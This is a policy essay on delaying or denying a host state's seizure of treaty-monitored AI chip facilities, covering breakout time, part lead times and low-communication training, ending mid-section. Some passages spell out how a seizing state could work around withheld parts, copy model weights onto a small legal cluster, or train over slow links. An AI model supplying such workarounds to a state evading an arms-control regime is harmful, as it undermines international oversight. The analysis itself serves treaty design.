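# Physical separation and facility-level denial measures against seizure of AI clusters

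## Why a monitored AI facility might be seized, and what can be done on site

Physical separation and facility-level denial measures are arrangements at a data center that delay or prevent anyone who takes it by force from using the AI chips inside. Some researchers want governments to limit AI development by international treaty. To make compliance verifiable, states would keep their AI chips at declared sites, called consolidated facilities, that are open to foreign inspectors. The host state, where the facility is located, could later expel the inspectors, keep the chips and use them for work the treaty forbids. Taking physical control of a facility in violation of the agreement is called a seizure.

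No such treaty is in force. The main example is a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

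### What an AI cluster consists of

The costly part of an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation. Researchers usually count accelerators in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which does just under 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which the manufacturer stacks and bonds into the same package as the calculating chip. Operators mount accelerators in servers, often eight to a server, and join the servers with fast network links to form a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

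Scher and colleagues point out that training a new model takes much higher bandwidth between chips than running a finished one (inference), so accelerators connected by slow cables can still answer users' questions but are of little use for training.

The chips also depend on the building's power and cooling. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting other equipment, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that a cooling system must remove. The largest new sites need gigawatts. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) notes that securing a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, and that losing key cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

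Accelerators are much harder to replace than some of the other parts. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips in them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, so a state that loses its accelerators can't simply order more from somewhere else. Unlike a substation, an H100 is also small enough to smuggle.

### Why gather the chips in monitored facilities

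Scher and colleagues would limit AI by capping the size of training runs. Their draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Nobody can see a training run from outside a building, so the draft controls chips, which are easier to track because they are expensive and specialized and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

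Nobody could keep a set of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly the cluster of a well-funded university lab, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The cap follows from the training limits, because 16 H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with a legal stock of chips would therefore make almost no progress.

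Everything larger goes into declared sites within 120 days. States give the coalition a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. At first, inspectors have continuing physical access, supported by cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors still can't tell what the hardware is doing, the operator has to switch it off, and someone has to keep checking that it stays off. Big data centers can remain where they are and in private hands. The clusters that would physically move are mostly those with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

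Monitoring chips remotely would allow them to stay where they are, but today's accelerators have weak security against a determined government. Scher and colleagues estimate that good remote controls will take two to five years to develop, with further time needed to build or retrofit chips. Until then, they see consolidating the chips as the only feasible course short of destroying the world's stock.

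Another reason they give is that chips in a few known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. (An earlier version of this commentary, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses "destroy" instead of "disable".) A state that expects to lose its chips has less to gain from cheating.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found consolidation only in the MIRI draft. But plans without consolidation can face the same problem. Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario summarized in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Those clusters would also be in the territory of a state that might abandon the agreement.

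### How consolidation creates the seizure problem

Consolidating AI chips at one site makes them easier to inspect, but also easier for the host government to seize. A government that wants a large cluster today has to find the chips, take them from their owners and get them working together. At a consolidated facility, the chips have already been collected, connected and inventoried. Inspectors can raise the alarm, but they can't stop the host's police or army from taking the building.

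The worry is how quickly a site could break the limit. A reference site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 10^15 useful FLOP per second, would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. Crossing that threshold would not in itself be a catastrophe, since developers had crossed it dozens of times by 2025, and a more dangerous project would take longer. Still, the same draft gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

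Consolidation accounts for only part of the seizure risk. Most accelerators are already in relatively few large data centers, which host governments could take over at any time. Brookings treats host states' leverage as a concern even without a treaty, partly because of the May 2025 agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in March 2026 have added concern about physical safety. A treaty would make a working cluster more valuable to seize, because if everyone else has stopped large-scale training, the state that seizes it would be the only one able to continue.

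The MIRI draft does provide for a state that leaves politely. It gives 12 months' notice, and during that year it hands its clusters over to approved control or has them made permanently inoperable. A state bent on seizure would do neither. Scher and colleagues know this, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons despite sanctions. For parties who worry about such exits they mention some stronger options:

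- The United States and China could install mutual killswitches, so that either could permanently shut off the other's clusters.
- Manufacturers could build new chips with locks that need continuing approval from several parties.
- Parties could move key infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

None of these made it into the treaty text, which "sticks to minimal deterrence methods".

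The third-country option is the most relevant of these because it takes the chips away from the state that most wants them. But the third country could seize the chips for itself or yield to pressure from a stronger neighbor. A host with few AI engineers and little spare electricity would be a safer choice than a rival superpower, but those shortages also make it a poor place to run a large data center.

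### Breakout time and response time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to do particular prohibited AI activities. In a seizure, it runs from the moment the host takes control to the completion of a specified prohibited activity, such as a training run of a given size. The activity has to be specified because the same site might have a breakout time of hours for one activity and months for another.

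Response time is the time the other parties need to detect the seizure, decide what to do and act effectively. An agreement is at risk when response time is longer than breakout time.

Detecting a seizure should be quick, since expelling inspectors is hard to miss, but deciding how to respond is harder. The draft's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. If the host is one of them, it can block any joint decision, and the other must act alone under an article that permits "protective actions", from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes.

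Gan models a related quantity, the response window, which is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance, as distinct from response time, which is the time it needs. In his illustrative model, a country six months behind a paused leader would take 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years in, because installed computing power keeps growing. Although Gan models a secret advance rather than an open seizure, the same growth would shorten breakout time at a consolidated facility if the parties let it keep adding chips.

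Scher and colleagues concede that their plan may be weak here because existing chips might make breakout time too short, "leaving little time for others to thwart" a state that defied the agreement. If the world instead decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a country a decade or more.

Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips running, because people benefit from using existing models and a treaty that preserves those benefits is easier to win support for. They are also optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would stop a rogue state. They do not think the longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting everything off.

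This is a reasonable trade-off for secret cheating, where good verification helps a lot. It is much less convincing for a seizure because, as they acknowledge, methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. Once the host's soldiers are in the building, there is little left to verify, and the outcome depends on how quickly other governments act. The choice they describe is also too stark. There are many options between a cluster that could start a forbidden run immediately and a world without AI chips, and measures at the facility would have to be among them.

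### Delay, denial and deterrence

On-site measures can delay, deny or deter a seizure. A measure causes delay if the host needs longer to reach its goal, but this helps only if other parties use the time. It achieves denial if the host gains less from the seizure, or nothing, for instance because half of the accelerators no longer work. Denial is more useful than delay when the response is slow or never comes, although a rich enough state can eventually rebuild, so even total denial amounts to a very long delay. A measure deters if the host expects beforehand to gain too little to attempt a seizure. The host must know about the measure and believe that it works, so a secret measure has no deterrent effect.

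Four kinds of measure are candidates:

- **Separate storage** keeps parts that a cluster needs in different places or under different custody, so that whoever seizes one site does not get a complete machine.
- **Partial assembly** leaves a cluster unfinished, so that the host must install, connect and test equipment before it can run a large job.
- **Reversible disablement** locks hardware so that it will not work until an authorized party unlocks it.
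- **Destruction in place** ruins hardware permanently where it stands, by means that someone has prepared beforehand.

Separate storage and partial assembly suit chips that would be idle anyway, such as those that operators must switch off because nobody can verify their use. They conflict with the reason for keeping chips in the MIRI plan, because an accelerator in a crate serves no users. Locks and prepared destruction can protect a cluster while it runs, but they carry the risk of false activation, in which someone locks or wrecks a working data center when no seizure is under way.

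No published proposal works out a full set of such measures. Koopmanschap and Barten found killswitches in four of the eight proposals they examined, but their tables have no category for separate storage, partial assembly or destruction in place. Their last resort is to shut down the whole facility, which they consider reliable because the operator can cut the power from a single point. This does not help against a seizure, because the host then controls that point. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers physical security, but it focuses on chips leaving the building. Jointly monitored fences, cameras and gates will catch a truckload of stolen accelerators, but they do nothing to stop a host from taking over the chips where they are.

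The law is no more developed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI systems, found no instrument in force that covers the servers, the computing hardware or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several of these points at once.

Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how to lengthen breakout time and how long it needs to be. Their one example of a way to lengthen it is dismantling the chip supply chain.

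## How much delay is needed, and against what kind of seizure

The breakout time needed depends on what the host wants to do with the chips, how well it has prepared, and how fast other governments can act. A facility that would delay an improvised seizure by two months might delay a well-planned one by only two weeks. Before choosing measures, the parties therefore need to specify what kind of host they are planning for, what it would do with the chips, and how long it must be delayed.

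Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement's compute threshold can be a total (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP per second). The MIRI draft uses a total for training runs and a speed for hardware outside monitored sites. Both matter after a seizure, because a run's total compute divided by the hardware's speed gives the time the run will take.

### Three kinds of seizure

A sudden seizure is the easy case for on-site measures. A government that meant to keep the agreement changes its mind within days, perhaps because of a coup, a war or a report that a rival is cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a domestic change in priorities as one way a state could very easily break an agreement that relies on a flexible mechanism. The government has soldiers in the building but no spare parts and no plan for working around whatever is missing. It may also lack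 engineers who know the site, since the operator's staff could refuse to help or go home. Other governments find out almost immediately because the inspectors call them.

In a planned seizure, the host spends months buying spare parts and training staff, then picks a moment when its rivals are distracted. The MIRI draft would allow much of this preparation. Its trade controls cover AI chips and the machines that make them, but not pumps, transformers or network cables, and parties may sell other advanced chips to each other without restriction. The host's engineers could also practice on the same model of accelerator, since anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitored sites.

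*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls inside AI hardware, distinguishes states that cheat in secret from states that break a treaty openly. According to the study, an openly defiant state might assign thousands of technical experts to find security flaws, then exploit them on its entire stock of accelerators. Its success would depend on how often modifying the chips works, what equipment is needed and how long each chip takes. At one hour per accelerator, 1,000 technicians would need 100 hours to modify all 100,000 accelerators at a site. A host that had found the flaws before the seizure would need only those 100 hours afterward.

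Large orders for spare switches or a sudden demand for data-center engineers could alert foreign intelligence agencies to the host's preparations, so a planned seizure may give warning that a sudden one would not.

In a slow takeover, the host never announces anything. It takes control in small steps, each with a legal excuse, and several provisions of the MIRI draft could supply one:

- Sites that matter for national security may get less extensive visits from foreign inspectors, so the host can declare one hall after another sensitive.
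- In an emergency "for safety or security reasons", owners can move chips first and report it as soon as practicable, instead of giving the usual notice and waiting for approval.
- Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation, to bring chips into monitored sites. A government could use the same power to take over the company that runs one.

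In a slow takeover, the parties may not agree on when breakout time began. The host can acknowledge each complaint within the 36 hours allowed and send an explanation within five days. If the Executive Council then reaches consensus, it can order a challenge inspection, which the host must admit within 24 hours. Meanwhile, the host's engineers may already be recovering missing parts and testing the cluster. A physical delay of several weeks does little good if it runs out before anyone calls the takeover a seizure.

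The best defense is probably to agree in advance on clear physical events that count as a seizure, such as inspectors being unable to count the stored parts for 48 hours. The parties could then react to those events instead of the host's motives.

The planned seizure is the most sensible of the three to design for, because a measure that delays a prepared host will delay an unprepared one for at least as long. A measure that works only against an improvised seizure is still useful in a coup, but it won't deter a government that can spend six months getting around it.

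### How to calculate the delay

Suppose that a cluster is missing some of its parts. For each one, the host can recover the original, replace it or find a way to work without it. It will choose whichever is quickest, so each part holds the host up for the shortest of those three times. The host can also work on all the parts at once, so the part that takes longest sets the overall delay. After that comes commissioning, the work of turning installed equipment into a cluster that runs reliably. In symbols:

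D = max(d₁, d₂, … dₙ) + c, where dᵢ = min(recoverᵢ, replaceᵢ, do withoutᵢ)

Here D is the delay, dᵢ is the time for which missing part i holds up the host, and c is commissioning time.

The delay is set by the fastest of the three routes, so making only one of them hard isn't enough. Locking a part in a vault on another continent might make recovery take a year, but if the host can buy a new one in 10 days, locking it away adds only 10 days.

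Withholding ten parts may add no more delay than withholding only the slowest one to replace, because the delay depends on the longest replacement time. As a made-up example, suppose the host can get nine of the parts within 10 days and the tenth in 40 days, and commissioning takes 15 days. The delay is 55 days, and it would be the same if the nine quicker parts had been on site all along.

Some of the delays do add up if the same few engineers have to deal with every missing part, or if the host can't test one part until another is in place. Withholding several parts also helps if the host already has one of them. If the host in the example had secretly bought the tenth part in advance, the delay would fall to 25 days. Without the other nine withheld, it would be no more than 15. Even so, the parties shouldn't count ten withheld parts as ten separate delays.

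If the host runs the cluster without a part, the cluster is usually slower, so the delay comes later, during the training run. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses dividing a cluster into small groups of chips, called pods, with low-bandwidth connections between them. Pods that train one model together must repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections that each pod has calculated for the model. If one exchange takes 10 hours, that may be enough to dissuade anyone from training across pods, since a run with 10,000 exchanges would spend more than 11 years on them.

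Compression could weaken this. Brown and Mazieka, studying the related problem of model theft, found that a thief could probably compress a model to about one bit per parameter. If 16-bit gradients compressed equally well, each exchange would take about 38 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take about eight and a half months. That is slow but no longer hopeless, and a host that controls the building can also install faster cables.

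A prepared host can shorten nearly everything in the formula. Stockpiling cuts the time to replace ordinary parts to almost nothing, practice reduces the time needed to work around a missing part, and trained staff speed up commissioning. Parts that other governments track or that few companies make are harder to stockpile, and parts held in another country are harder to recover. Against a planned seizure, the delay has to come from such parts.

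Breakout time is this delay plus the time needed for the run itself:

B = D + C / S

C is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, and S is the speed of the chips the host can use. This is a minimum because it assumes that the host already has working training code and data and succeeds on the first attempt. A government with little experience of training large models would probably need several attempts.

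### What the reference site could do

The reference site's 100,000 H100-equivalents together do 10^20 useful FLOP per second, or 10^15 per chip. The per-chip figure comes from a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, settings they call "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the chips would be about half as fast and all the times below would double.

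If the host seizes the site intact, D is close to zero. The run would pass the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in about 2.8 hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11.6 days. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models not far from the frontier in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The reference site could do either training run in 11 to 14 hours.

Now suppose the parties have stored most of the accelerators and left only some running. The table shows how long the running share would take by itself.

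| Usable H100-equivalents | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 16 | 72 days | 2 years | about 200 years |

Storing hardware gives little protection if the accelerators still running are enough for what the host wants to do. With 99 percent of the site's 100,000 accelerators in storage, the remaining 1,000 would still reach 10^24 FLOP in 11.6 days, wherever the others were stored.

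Storing chips greatly delays a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the host needs 60 days to bring the stored chips into use, it finishes the run after about 71 days. Starting early on the 1,000 running chips saves less than a day. An arrangement that works very well against one forbidden activity can therefore be nearly useless against another.

The treaty's own limit of 10^24 FLOP is an awkward target because it is deliberately low. To keep a seized site below that limit for months, the parties would have to leave almost nothing running. A target of 10^26 FLOP is more practical, but the host could then exceed the treaty's limit fairly soon after a seizure.

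A target in FLOP also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. Their draft restricts such research, but if the trend continued anyway, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 10^25 in two years, and the intact reference site could train it in a little over a day. Better methods would shorten the training run but not the time needed to recover a part from another country or commission a cluster, so physical delay would have to provide a larger share of breakout time over the years.

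### When the host also gets trained models

The discussion so far has assumed that the host must train a model from scratch, but a host that seizes a building with model weights inside may not need a large training run. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them is a copy of the model. Consolidated facilities would have weights on site because they would spend much of their time running existing models for users.

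The seizing party could modify a seized model. The MIRI draft counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main limit. The intact reference site would pass that cap in 17 minutes, and 1,000 accelerators would pass it in 28 hours. Barnett and Scher note more generally that if someone can make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a particular purpose), then the dangerous amount of compute is low.

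The host could also use a seized model as it is. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through ordinary use. They add that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement would have to control use as well as training. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so this case deserves more weight now than Scher and colleagues gave it.

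When the host only wants to run a model, the C / S term disappears and breakout time is the time needed to get some servers working. The number of chips still matters because it determines how many copies of the model can run at once. With 1,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, the host gets about 1 percent as much work out of the model each day, but the work starts on the first day.

Storing accelerators elsewhere does not protect the model's weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that getting around licensing restrictions might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, while stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one device. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the host could copy the model and run it on a cluster small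 enough to be legal.

Limits on how fast data can leave a site, which some researchers favor as protection against theft over the network, don't help when the thief has the building and the disks. The parties would have to keep the most capable models away from sites they don't trust, or encrypt them with keys the host doesn't have. Encryption doesn't fully protect a model, because the model has to be decrypted somewhere while it runs.

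### How long other governments need

No published work estimates how long governments would take to respond to the seizure of an AI facility. Two papers from 2026 contain figures close enough to such an estimate that readers might use them instead.

Gan asks how long two rivals would both keep a pause in frontier AI if either could cheat in secret. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the cheater gets 1.0, as in a race. Monitoring makes timely detection more likely, but neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race.

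This gives a lower and an upper limit on monitoring. To deter cheating, monitoring has to produce at least 0.383 / w findings per month, where w is the response window in months. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5, the ratio of the gain from successful cheating to the gain from cooperation. At the price Gan assumes, the most that either country will pay for is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings per month. The limits meet when w is 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

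As computing power grows, a cheater needs less time to catch up. Gan assumes that the installed stock doubles every six months, even during the pause. The catch-up time therefore falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on his model no longer supports cooperation. If a response takes two months to carry out, that point comes at month 10.9. A country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so at the same monitoring cost the agreement could never begin.

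The 6.89 months comes from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says that no evidence guides two of the main ones, so it does not estimate the response time to a seizure. It also depends on the chance of catching a secret program, whereas a host that throws out the inspectors has already revealed what it is doing. In Gan's model, the other country responds by restarting its own AI development, but the parties to a halt would want to stop the host.

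The usefulness of on-site measures depends especially on how the other country would respond to cheating. If both countries keep their clusters in pieces, a country that responds by restarting has to reassemble its own cluster first. If reassembly takes each country two extra months, the delays would roughly cancel out. Physical delay is more useful when the response doesn't require a cluster, as with sanctions or an airstrike.

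If the reference site also doubled in size every six months, it would have 400,000 H100-equivalents after a year and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 2.9 days instead of 11.6. The MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to limit yearly chip production for reasons like this, and a cap on the size of each site would also help.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so he sets the notice period to match. This is fairly short for a treaty,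 at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The START nuclear arms treaty required six months and its successor, New START, three.

A state that seizes a facility gives no notice, so a notice period can't show how much time the others would have. Finke also assumes that the members can't halt one another's AI development, which is what denial measures are supposed to change. His figure describes how long a country that has the chips would take to build everything around them, so it belongs with the replacement times in the delay formula. If a host can build as fast as the fastest company has, removing everything except the accelerators might delay it by about four months, or less if the building, power supply and cooling were still there.

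States' response times to nuclear programs have varied too much to give a single estimate of the delay needed. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, nine days after Israel began bombing them, although both countries had been watching the program for many years. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the Security Council sanctions that Scher and colleagues cite came only after its nuclear test in 2006.

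A reasonable working target for delay is one month if the other parties have military or cyber operations ready, and six months if they depend on sanctions and negotiation. Both figures are guesses, and North Korea suggests that six months could be far too short. To keep the reference site from finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in that time, on-site measures would have to add about 18 days for the one-month target and 170 days for the six-month target. The parties could leave at most about 38,600 accelerators running for the first target and 6,400 for the second, assuming the host never got the rest to work. For a 10^24 FLOP run, the limits would be about 390 and 64.

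## Storing the parts of a cluster in different places

The most direct way to stop a seized cluster from working is to remove a part it needs and keep that part out of the host's reach. In the delay formula, the resulting delay is the time the host needs to recover the part, replace it or do without it, whichever is shortest. For nearly every part of a data center, at least one of these is quick. Accelerators are the main exception, and only if the parties store them in another country.

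### Which parts are worth removing

In 2026, commercial buyers waited a long time for almost everything in an AI data center. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that new orders for Nvidia's B300, a newer accelerator than the H100, took 26 to 40 weeks in November. Linesight's *Supply chain*, a 2026 survey by a construction consultancy, has the fullest figures for cooling and electrical equipment. It gives lead times of 30-odd to 40 weeks for most switchgear in the Americas, while McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear.

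Estimates for transformers vary even more. McKinsey gives up to 50 weeks, Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives an average of 128 weeks, and pv magazine (2026) gives up to four years for high-capacity units. Much of the difference is probably due to size. The 128-week average also dates from the second quarter of 2025, although webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) repeated it as current in April 2026.

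| Part | Can it come out undamaged? | Wait for a new order | Who else in the host state has one | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes, usually as a board of eight | 26–40 weeks (B300); 14–26 weeks (GB300 racks) | Other monitored sites; owners of small legal sets | No AI work |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | Comes only as part of the accelerator | Nobody, separately | The accelerator is useless |
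| Server memory and storage drives | Yes, in minutes | Shortage until at least late 2028 | Cloud companies, banks, universities | Servers don't start, or have no data to train on |
| Network switches | Yes | No reliable figure | Cloud and telephone companies | Servers can't work on one job |
| Optical links and cables | Yes | Some makers sold out to early 2029 | Cloud and telephone companies | Only servers a few meters apart can connect |
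| Cooling units | Yes, after draining | About 24–40 weeks | Factories, hospitals, other data centers | Chips slow down, then shut off within minutes |
| Power shelves (which convert electricity for the servers) | Yes | No reliable figure; 30–40 weeks for related equipment | Data centers with similar racks | Racks have no power |
| Switchgear (breakers and switches for the building's supply) | Yes, with the power off | 30–80 weeks | Utilities and factories | Halls have no power |
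| Transformers | Yes, with cranes and heavy trucks | About 1–4 years | Utilities and heavy industry | The site has no grid power |

These waits apply to ordinary customers. Much of a long lead time is spent waiting for a factory production slot, and a government that has just seized a data center won't wait its turn. It will take the part from another owner, so the number of other owners in the country matters more than the lead time.

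Withholding electrical equipment may not keep a host country from running a seized cluster for long, even though the equipment is cheap, essential and slow to replace. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* notes that it may make up less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, yet a delay in any link of the power chain can halt the whole project. But a country able to power the reference site has other large transformers in its substations. The site would need about 150 megawatts, which two or three of them could supply, and moving one might take a few weeks, though both figures are rough estimates. The host could also bring in generators and start with a few thousand accelerators. Removing the transformers would also shut the site down for its legitimate users.

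Cooling has the same weakness, because a host can take chillers from a factory or run fewer chips. Scarcity also varies by region. Large generators have lead times of 100 to 105 weeks in the Americas. The Asia-Pacific and Gulf edition of Linesight's *Supply chain* lists 85 to 90 weeks, and it attributes the region's shorter waits for standard electrical equipment to strong local manufacturing. According to webhosting.today, China has about 60 percent of the world's capacity to make power transformers, so a Chinese host could probably build its own.

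Server memory, the ordinary kind that plugs into a slot, has become hard to buy. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory maker, complained that his company couldn't get enough even with contracts. Micron, one of the largest manufacturers, had committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output by October, according to Swain (2026) in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*.

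The reference site's 12,500 servers might hold 32 memory modules each, for a total of 400,000. At the September price, the chips on them would cost roughly $600 million. The host state could afford that but might not find a seller. It wouldn't need one, because it can send technicians to pull modules out of ordinary cloud servers. A single cloud company with 50,000 such servers and 16 modules in each has 800,000. Smaller modules would often work too, since Swain reports that cloud providers have already moved some servers from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones.

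Withholding storage drives would achieve even less. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), at four bytes each, takes 60 terabytes and fits on eight large drives. Saving copies of the model during training takes more space, but far too little to make drives a serious obstacle.

Optical transceivers look more promising. These finger-sized plugs turn electrical signals into light and back, and large clusters need them because copper cables carry very fast signals only a few meters. For the reference site, a full-speed network with three layers of switches would need about 300,000 links and up to 600,000 transceivers, which would all fit in a few shipping containers. Transceivers that process light on a silicon chip need an indium phosphide laser, because silicon can guide light but can't generate it (Tom's Hardware, *Lumentum CEO says the indium phosphide shortage will become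 worse than memory*). By October 2026, Lumentum, a leading supplier, had orders into early 2029 and expected to leave about 70 percent of the demand for some products unmet in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *订单排到2029年！光通信巨头：缺口高达70%，看不到尽头*). The laser shortage also affects the densest network switches (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*).

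However, transceivers are mass-produced. Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* forecasts that factories will ship about 150 million of the fastest types across 2026 and 2027. The reference site's 600,000 would be 0.4 percent of that, or about three days' output. A host with a transceiver factory could take over its output, so withholding transceivers is a much weaker measure against China than against the United States. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that a proposed US ban on new Chinese transceivers could leave American accelerators idle, because Western suppliers don't yet have the capacity to replace the Chinese parts.

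That leaves the accelerators, which are hard to buy, take from anyone else or do without. Nvidia has indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027, according to *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). Consumer hardware is a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

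The host would most likely take replacements from another monitored site in the same country. If it is willing to seize one site, it may well seize all of them, so the parties have to set limits for the state as a whole. The six-month target for a 10^26 FLOP run would then leave only about 6,400 H100-equivalents running in the whole country. That might be acceptable for a small country with one large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, and 6,400 would be about 0.6 percent of those. The host may also have uncounted chips, since hundreds of thousands to millions of chips worldwide have no known owner.

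### Why high-bandwidth memory can't be stored separately

Once an accelerator is finished, storing its high-bandwidth memory in one country and its processor in another isn't practical, though separating them would seem to make both useless to a thief. The packaging plant mounts the memory stacks beside the processor on a thin piece of silicon, joins them through thousands of microscopic solder bumps, and seals the joints with resin. A skilled laboratory might get a stack off, but it would probably ruin the stack or the chip next to it. Nobody could do this for 100,000 accelerators and expect to reassemble them later.

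"Separate memory" can therefore mean server memory, which is easy to remove but also easy for a host to replace, or chips that the manufacturer hasn't packaged yet. In the second case, the parties could keep the processor chips in one country and the memory stacks in another, and have a plant combine them only when the agreement allowed more accelerators.

A host that seized unpackaged calculating chips would need both the memory and a packaging line to use them. Few companies make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the packaging method used for frontier accelerators, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Packaging capacity is also hard to buy. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is spending billions of dollars to expand and reserve packaging and testing capacity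 through 2028.

Storing chips unpackaged could delay a host without its own packaging industry by a year or more, though this is a guess, since nobody has tried to build a packaging line after a seizure. But it does nothing about the roughly 20 million frontier chips that already exist. It also slows legitimate use, because the owner would have to wait for a packaging slot before getting any accelerators. It suits new production under a long halt, when nobody expects to need the chips soon.

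### Training with a weaker network

The main reason to withhold switches and transceivers is that accelerators normally exchange model updates after each training step, every few seconds, and would spend most of their time waiting if the network were slow.

Low-communication training gets around this. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups average their results and continue. A host could use this method inside a seized building, where it would have 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each. The accelerators within a server would still have fast connections to one another, because those connections are part of the board.

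So far, people have trained only fairly small models over slow links. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If a frontier run takes 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the decentralized run took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, which is at most about the limit in the MIRI draft.

This is weak evidence that the method fails at larger scales. Companies with enough accelerators for a frontier run usually have a fast network too, so they have little reason to try it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. A host with all its servers in one building could do this more easily because it could lay its own cables.

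A rough calculation shows how much network a 10^26 FLOP run at the reference site might need. The assumptions favor the host.

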